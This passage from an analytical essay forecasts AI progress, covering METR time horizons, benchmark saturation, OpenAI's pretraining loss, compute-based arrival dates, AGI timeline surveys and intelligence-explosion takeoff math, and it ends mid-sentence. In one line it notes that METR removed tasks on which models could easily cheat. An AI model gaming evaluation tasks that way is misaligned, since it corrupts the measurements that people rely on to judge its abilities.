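Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the Wharton data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the old suite. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the estimate was not yet strong evidence against the ceiling. METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) soon gave a lower figure of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

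Part of the increase comes from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts the ceiling at 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval. In March 2026, METR reported that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without the publicly available tasks, on which the model did especially well. Correcting for errors in the human task times might reduce the horizons of leading models by another 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Both reductions together would bring Opus 4.6's horizon down to about 5 hours, close to the raised ceiling, so the evidence available in March did not conclusively rule out the ceiling.

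By November this was no longer tenable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The two-part model did little better. Its reasoning part reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, so from then on reasoning alone could at most double the total time horizon. The model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and one more seven-month doubling from 173 minutes gives just under 6 hours for early June. The model's ceiling was therefore probably no higher than about 12 hours, unless base capability still had much room to grow. Opus 4.6 was already at about that level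 in February.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of less than 4 hours for February 2026, or about 6 hours on the new suite. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. By March she considered this much too conservative. The original exponential's growth rate was too slow, so the logistic curve's failure does not vindicate it. That failure is typical of curves fitted before a ceiling is visible.

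### Running out of long tasks

The very wide interval for Opus 4.6 shows that the time horizon can saturate too. METR's January suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just 5 of these, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends almost entirely on these 31.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 take exactly eight hours and that β is 1. The horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the odds of success:

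| Tasks completed, out of 31 | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 hours |
| 19 | 13 hours |
| 22 | 20 hours |
| 25 | 33 hours |
| 28 | 75 hours |
| 31 | no upper limit |

Three more successes add about four hours to a model's estimated horizon near the top of the table and about forty near the bottom. As a model approaches a perfect score, luck on a few tasks can change this estimate several-fold. The estimate becomes too uncertain to show the trend, rather than leveling off as a test score would.

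Faulty tasks can still create a false ceiling. If a scoring error makes three of the 31 impossible, no model can get a horizon above 75 hours. METR removed 15 tasks in January, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat on them.

These problems affect the horizon of any one model more than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't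 change the doubling time. METR might also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

### Reasoning models and the ECI

The ECI showed no sign of levelling off in 2024 or 2025. Its growth rate roughly doubled around the middle of 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and stayed fairly steady afterwards. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in three of the four capability measures it checked, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics.

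The exception was an index based on the WeirdML benchmark, for which a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on such restricted conditions in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and learns from its successes and failures. Several other things changed at about the same time, including how much computation models used when answering, so the cause is hard to isolate.

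The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist splits the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread started in 2024. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company therefore accelerated once, at different times, and the best available models as a group did not speed up fourfold.

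This matters because the cause of Anthropic's recent progress is disputed. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI-assisted research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's similar jump in 2024 to research by AI agents, which were not yet good enough. The public ECI data fit both accounts. METR had additional evidence, but Anthropic required it to redact much of the most informative part.

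The acceleration may not last if reinforcement learning caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing budgets. For example, if a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning and increases that amount tenfold a year while the total stays the same, the share reaches 100% after two years. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Growth would then return to a slower exponential, with no ceiling on capability.

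### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Researchers can check progress without benchmarks by using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to reason or answer questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of this loss on a fixed collection of the company's own code. Pachocki argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors and that developers should use loss as a shared measure.

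*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, but leaves an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the newer rate means the probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17% a year on average, compared with about 2% before.

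Most scaling laws would predict the opposite. Suppose that loss follows the kind of curve that Gundlach and his co-authors fitted to their experiments:

L = E + A C^(−α)

Here *C* is effective compute in pretraining and *E* is the loss of a perfect model. If *C* grows at rate *g*, loss *L* falls at rate *αg*(*L* − *E*), so the same growth in compute reduces loss more slowly as loss approaches *E*. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must therefore grow more than seven times as fast in OOMs per year, unless *α* has changed.

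That is less extraordinary than it sounds, because OpenAI's earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, but OpenAI then returned to smaller models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A forecaster with only the earlier data in late 2025 would have had good reason to think that pretraining had reached its ceiling. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the newer data as evidence that it had not.

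The flat years also lend some support to the two-part Wharton model, which puts the inflection point of base capability in November 2024, during a period when OpenAI's base models were hardly improving. But base capability apparently started rising faster again in 2026, which a logistic curve cannot do after its inflection point.

Capability also kept rising while pretraining loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of the following year. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. One source of progress can level off for years while another keeps capability rising.

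### Why did loss start falling faster?

AI-assisted research is one possible cause of the break in February 2026. By 2026, AI systems wrote much of the leading companies' code and ran many of their experiments, so improvements that once took a year might now take a few months. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new pretraining methods, possibly as early as 2027, but this forecast does not show that AI caused the earlier break.

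LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a delayed catch-up instead. *gw's Shortform* argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. The company then solved its technical problems and used the accumulated improvements all at once in a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than its recent base models had used, so it could follow up with larger runs in quick succession. Another large run usually takes three to four months, which fits within the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw does not claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation that others have to beat.

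The catch-up explanation fits the long flat period well. If it is correct, the average over the whole record is a better guide than the slope since February. On that average, loss has fallen by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year since late 2022, about twice the old rate. A catch-up should fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute, while AI-assisted research should keep loss falling quickly, or even faster as the assistants improve. Nine months of data is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, and both could be partly true.

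Some of the apparent break might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even when the model is no worse. That could have hidden some progress and made the slope before 2026 too flat, but it would not explain a steep fall among models that use the same tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that the test collection is small. Code is also a narrow test, and training on more or better code would reduce this loss faster than loss on ordinary prose.

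The ECI and METR's own capability index do not show a matching break. On 5 December 2026, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A reasoning model can often do better by writing out more intermediate work, but a stronger base model may not improve at this to the same degree. METR calls the idea a hypothesis, and the research note presenting it had less review than METR's usual reports.

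*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, adds a second set of data, Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time. This makes a general plateau in pretraining less plausible, since two companies with separate data and methods both report progress. It does not explain why OpenAI's loss fell so suddenly. Differences in tokenizers and test data make it risky to compare the height or steepness of the two curves. Kaplan stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so even a perfectly measured curve would miss part of the progress.

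### Shorter horizons on real work

All these measures may overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. Because METR had not measured every model, he uses horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

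The gap is larger for the best models available. The conversion gives a leading 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

He attributes the difference to the way researchers build benchmarks. A computer can score a task only if success is clearly defined, and such tasks leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. Other evidence supports him. Kwa and colleagues found that models did much worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reports weaker performance on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

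Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. The conversion has to extrapolate the relation between ECI scores and time horizons into a range where METR has few reliable horizons, so a small error in the slope of that relation could produce a large error in the estimated hours. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

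Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published much less about its internal work. A lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best available model with the internal figures of two particular companies, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

The reply about impossible tasks may be the strongest. Real assignments sometimes depend on missing information, broken systems or a decision that only a manager can make. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible at any length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If β is 1, this cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter of its length without impossible tasks. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to a twentieth, and at 20% or more the model can't reach 80% success at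 any task length. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce most of Naam's gap. It could also keep the internal horizon short for years while models improved greatly on everything else.

If performance on real work trailed the benchmarks by a constant factor of 33, it would grow at the same rate but about five doublings behind, which is less than two years at one doubling every 131 days. Slower growth on real work would be a more serious problem for extrapolating the benchmark trend, because the gap would widen. Naam's comparison suggests that growth on real work is slower, but the evidence covers only a few months at one company.

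METR's November update included tasks that are hard to score automatically. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Even so, the newest models had improved. METR rated the best evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while those from Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models were "borderline above the bar".

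## How saturation changes arrival dates

In a compute-based timeline, a given level of AI arrives when developers' projected effective compute reaches the amount that level requires. Suppose it requires 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute than developers have today. Suppose also that training compute keeps growing by 0.7 OOM (fivefold) a year, as it has since 2020, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.5 OOM (about threefold) a year. The gap then closes by 1.2 OOM a year, so the AI arrives in five years.

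Now suppose that after two years compute growth drops to 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5-fold, the rate at which sales of AI computing power have grown lately. Developers have covered 2.4 OOM by then. The other 3.6 OOM take four years at the new total of 0.9 a year, so the AI arrives after six years. If yearly algorithmic gains halve at the same moment, it takes about seven and a half. The table adds a second AI that needs 12 OOM:

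| What happens after two years | Total growth (OOM a year) | Arrival, 6 OOM needed | Arrival, 12 OOM needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.2 | 5 years | 10 years |
| Compute growth slows to 0.4 | 0.9 | 6 years | 12.7 years |
| Compute growth slows and algorithmic gains halve | 0.65 | 7.5 years | 16.8 years |
| Compute stops growing | 0.5 | 9.2 years | 21.2 years |
| Effective compute levels off at a ceiling of 5 OOM | falls to 0 | never | never |

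The same slowdown causes a longer delay when the requirement is higher, because more of the growth needed to reach it happens at the slower rate. Slower growth in both inputs delays the AI with the lower requirement by two and a half years and the one with the higher requirement by almost seven. The fourth row is probably too optimistic, since some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs.

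### How close a ceiling has to be

A ceiling below the requirement rules out arrival altogether, at least with present methods. The effect of a ceiling above it depends on how early growth starts to slow. On an ordinary logistic curve, effective compute grows at nearly its full rate until it is within about a factor of ten of the ceiling. Forecasters sometimes apply the ceiling to the logarithm instead, so that each year's gain in OOMs shrinks as the total rises. In the simplest version, the yearly gain falls in proportion to the OOMs still left below the ceiling. Both columns start at 1.2 OOM a year and need 6:

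| Ceiling above today's level | Arrival, ordinary logistic curve | Arrival, OOM gains shrink steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 5 OOM | never | never |
| 6.3 OOM (twice the requirement) | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| 7 OOM | 5.0 years | 11.4 years |
| 8 OOM | 5.0 years | 9.2 years |
| 12 OOM | 5.0 years | 6.9 years |
| 20 OOM | 5.0 years | 5.9 years |

On an ordinary logistic curve, a ceiling only twice the requirement delays arrival by about three months. If gains shrink steadily, the same ceiling delays it by eleven years, and even a ceiling a million times the requirement delays it by almost two. A ceiling therefore matters only if it is near or below the requirement, but "near" can mean within a factor of two or within several orders of magnitude, depending on the curve. Early data can help distinguish the two cases, because steadily shrinking gains would visibly slow the trend long before the ceiling,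 while an ordinary logistic curve would show little slowdown until close to it.

### Biological anchors

The best-known compute-based timeline, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), put a limit on every input. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra estimated it from comparisons with biology. One anchor was a network that does about as much computation as a human brain. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. The anchors spanned more than fifteen orders of magnitude, and she weighted them by how plausible she found them.

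*Transformative AI and Compute* describes Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which models the supply of compute with curves that level off on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after improving by 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) by 2100. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit of between 1 and 5 OOM. Spending on one training run can rise to about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The median date for transformative AI is around 2050.

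Cotra's forecast now looks too late to most forecasters, mainly because her growth rates were too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later data, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. Her figures for spending and price-performance were fairly close, although she left out longer training runs. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure is 200%. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow by the roughly 12 orders of magnitude in question at the rate she expected, and 12 years at the measured rate.

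Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was the study of AlexNet, whose performance was easy to match by later standards, and she adjusted the study's rate of progress downwards. In 2023 Davidson added AI's own contribution to research and got a median arrival date of 2043. Crox found that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates.

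At least one of Cotra's limits was also too low. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, it passed the lowest limit, 1 OOM, in a little over two years and has now gained nearly 3 OOM. The 6 OOM limit on hardware remains untested, because price-performance has improved by only about 1 OOM since 2020. She also used single values instead of ranges for several growth rates. Astral Codex Ten points out that her model consequently gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

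### Time horizons when compute slows

Cotra gave compute and algorithms separate curves. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link them. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency *A* improves through experiments that use an amount of compute *E*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much progress additional experiments bring. When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If companies also keep the split between training and experiments constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

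Under this rule, when compute growth in the worked case falls from 0.7 to 0.4 OOM a year, algorithmic growth falls in the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.29. The AI then arrives after about seven and a quarter years instead of six.

The argument depends on a power law between effective compute and time horizon, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same training methods. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within each family, and for 95% after a correction for how well each developer had balanced model size against data. The slope implies that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. But two families are limited evidence, and the curve bent down slightly at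 its upper end.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than under simple extrapolation. This delay is longer because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows. If the slight downward bend is real and continues, the delays would be longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

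These dates assume the horizon doubles every seven months, but recent doublings have been faster. If it instead doubles every 131 days from the estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reaches one month of work (about 167 hours) in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then not delay that milestone, though it could still delay much longer horizons. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, but it affects the date less than the doubling time does, since an error of a factor of two moves the date by only 131 days.

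METR expects slower compute growth to have a milder effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that it will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that companies will partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, companies can't compensate this way because new algorithms come only from experiments, which need compute.

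### Why the yearly chance may fall

These calculations are harder when the compute requirement is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12 OOM above today's level. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year, it covers a tenth of that range annually, so each year has a 10% chance of being the year AI arrives. After five years, the total chance is 50%. If growth then drops to 0.4 OOM a year, each later year adds only 3.3 percentage points, and covering the other half of the range takes fifteen years.

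The chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened yet, also falls. In the fifth year, it is 10 out of the remaining 60 percentage points, or 17%. In the sixth, it is 3.3 out of 50, or 7%. It later rises slowly, but only because the example sets an upper limit on the requirement. If effective compute stopped growing at 6 OOM, the total chance of arrival would stay at 50%.

There is a case for expecting advanced AI either fairly soon or much later. Compute is growing unusually fast, but this can't last long because spending would outgrow the economy. Each year of current growth therefore covers more of the possible compute requirements for AGI than a later year will. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, forecasters should delay their expected date by more than a few years, because the remaining possible requirements are higher and developers are approaching them more slowly.

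Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, published in 2023, produces this pattern. For its requirement, it uses a scaling law to estimate when human judges could no longer reliably tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a cheaper route than imitating human reasoning. The model then caps spending on one training run at a share of world output, most likely between 0.01% and 1.5%, and also caps total algorithmic gains. If a trend without limits would reach *v* and the limit is *l*, the model uses

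l(1 − e^(−v/l))

When *v* is a tenth of the limit, this is only 5% below the trend. When *v* equals the limit, it is 37% below. As on an ordinary logistic curve, the cap makes little difference until the trend gets close to it. The model's published probabilities for TAI imply these yearly chances:

| Period | Total chance by the end | Average yearly chance, if TAI has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
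| 2023 to 2030 | 57% | 11% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 85% | 5% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 91% | 1% |

Epoch AI's extrapolation gives a median date of 2029 and a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2084. Epoch AI does not present these figures as its overall view, and it notes that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

### Research by AI instead of more compute

The argument that the chance of arrival falls when compute growth slows assumes that nothing else will take over as a driver of progress, but AI systems that do research might. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on researchers as well as experiments. They use an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which gives labour about twice as much weight as compute. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than the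 50% cut when progress depends on compute alone.

Much faster growth in research labour would change the result. In the worked case, compute growth drops to 0.4 OOM a year, so algorithms would have to gain 0.8 OOM a year to keep the total at 1.2. With the appendix's figures, effective research labour would have to grow elevenfold every year for that. No company can hire at that rate, but AI systems might supply the labour for a while if they can do researchers' work and companies can spare the chips to run them. In the appendix's formula, labour can make up for scarce experiments without limit, which may overstate how much extra labour would help.

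METR's study of Anthropic offers some evidence that this has begun. METR spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). Its central estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, though the public version leaves out the supporting evidence. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. If that is right, and AI systems become good enough at research before compute growth slows, the yearly chance of arrival could keep rising after the slowdown. If compute growth slowed before then, AI research would not offset the effect on arrival dates.

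### 2027 or 2050

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier because of the METR study. In August 2026 its most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group counts AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expect this in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

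They started from METR's two figures. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
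| Extrapolate staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the research speed-up gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company. The February date also moves later when the model has to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. The simple extrapolations don't include a ceiling, which is reasonable over a single year because the known limits on chips, power and money are unlikely to stop growth by the end of 2027. Misjudging the recent rate of progress would distort the forecast more than leaving out a ceiling. If the remaining gap equals two years of progress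 at the old rate, AI would close it in about 13 months at 1.9 times that rate, but in about 22 months at 1.1 times.

The other weak point is the estimate of how much effective compute would automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they first based this estimate on METR's time horizons. They call it a huge weakness that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. In August they added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers, and they prefer the one based on speedup. The new estimates replace one uncertain threshold with others that are perhaps easier to observe.

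Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that 99% of AI research and development would be automated around 2032. He published it in February, before METR's study of Anthropic.

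*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey taken in April and May, gives much later dates. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

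These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the 2050 median implies only about a 40% overall chance of AGI by that year. Including that 20% would move the median to the late 2050s, if the panel's medians can be combined this way.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the forecasts using different milestones. A company could automate its own AI research long before AI matched professionals in every occupation, and a panel may take years to agree that AI has matched them. But AI that automates all white-collar work would meet most of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and the AI Futures Project gives that about even odds before 2028. The two groups therefore also disagree about the pace of AI. The survey panel answered six months before METR's report, and its members may since have changed their minds. They had expected the longest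 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Which way the errors have run

Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list as a basic weakness of the field. Short-range forecasts offer more evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own, and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

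| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
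| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

Leaders of AI companies erred slightly the other way. Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Progress has also been a little slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, moving at 70–90% of the pace it described. Todd's own median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far, so the errors concern what AI can do and earn much more than its effect on the wider economy.

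These misses are correlated. Capability began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have predicted too little progress on almost every question. Test scores exaggerate such errors because near the middle of a test's S-curve a small gain in ability adds many points, so a forecaster who was a year late on ability could miss the score by half the scale.

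Forecasters have also overcorrected. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) describes how members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The recent record is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume an early return to slower growth. It is weak evidence about ceilings, because while a trend is still rising, every forecast that includes a slowdown will look too pessimistic, even one that has the right ceiling but puts the slowdown a few years too early.

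## How saturation changes takeoff speed

When people do all the research, AI improves only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy computing power. Once AI systems can do research, each improvement helps them make the next one. This feedback loop could speed up progress even if companies added no more chips. How long the speedup lasts depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

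### The feedback equation

Forecasters describe the strength of the loop by the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. They estimate *r* by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and cumulative research input. If efficiency doubles twice in the time that cumulative input takes to double once, *r* is 2. This *r* is unrelated to the growth rate of a logistic curve, which is also written *r*.

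Suppose that compute is fixed and AI does all the research. Software efficiency is proportional to *I*^*r*, where *I* is all the research done so far. For efficiency to double, *I* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. The time a doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

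2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a month, the later ones add up as follows:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

At 0.8, progress continues but keeps slowing down. At 1 it is exponential, and at 1.2 it accelerates so much that an infinite number of doublings would take only 9.2 months. No software can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then. *From AGI to ASI* notes that frictions typically bend such growth into an S-shape well before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when they will set in for AI research.

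*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more general factor, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where *p* is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. The simple equation sets *p* to 1. The paper's median is 0.3, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share computing power for experiments. A lower *p* makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, but the line between them stays at *r* = 1.

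### Where returns start to fall

A ceiling can end acceleration long before software reaches it. Put the ceiling 20 doublings away, which is a factor of about a million, or 6 OOM. Let *r* fall in a straight line from 1.2 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. After *n* doublings,

r = 1.2 (1 − n/20)

This drops below 1 after 3.3 doublings, when software is only ten times as efficient as at the start. Growth then continues but no longer accelerates, and each doubling soon takes longer than the last.

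Now let *r* stay at 1.2 for 16 doublings and fall to 0 over the final four. The ceiling and the starting value are the same as before, but acceleration lasts for 16.7 doublings. The first doubling again takes a month:

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Time if *r* falls from the start | Time if *r* falls only near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16× | 3.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 8 | 256× | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |
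| 12 | about 4,100× | 23 months | 6.9 months |
| 15 | about 33,000× | 212 months | 7.5 months |

After four doublings, the two cases are only about a week apart, so early data would hardly distinguish them. If *r* falls from the start, the fifteenth doubling alone takes 11 years, and software nearly stops improving at around 3% of its ceiling. The gap is smaller when *p* is 0.3, but 15 doublings still take 23 months in one case and 12 in the other.

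Raising the ceiling helps less than one might expect. When *r* falls in a straight line, acceleration lasts for a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where *r* is the starting value:

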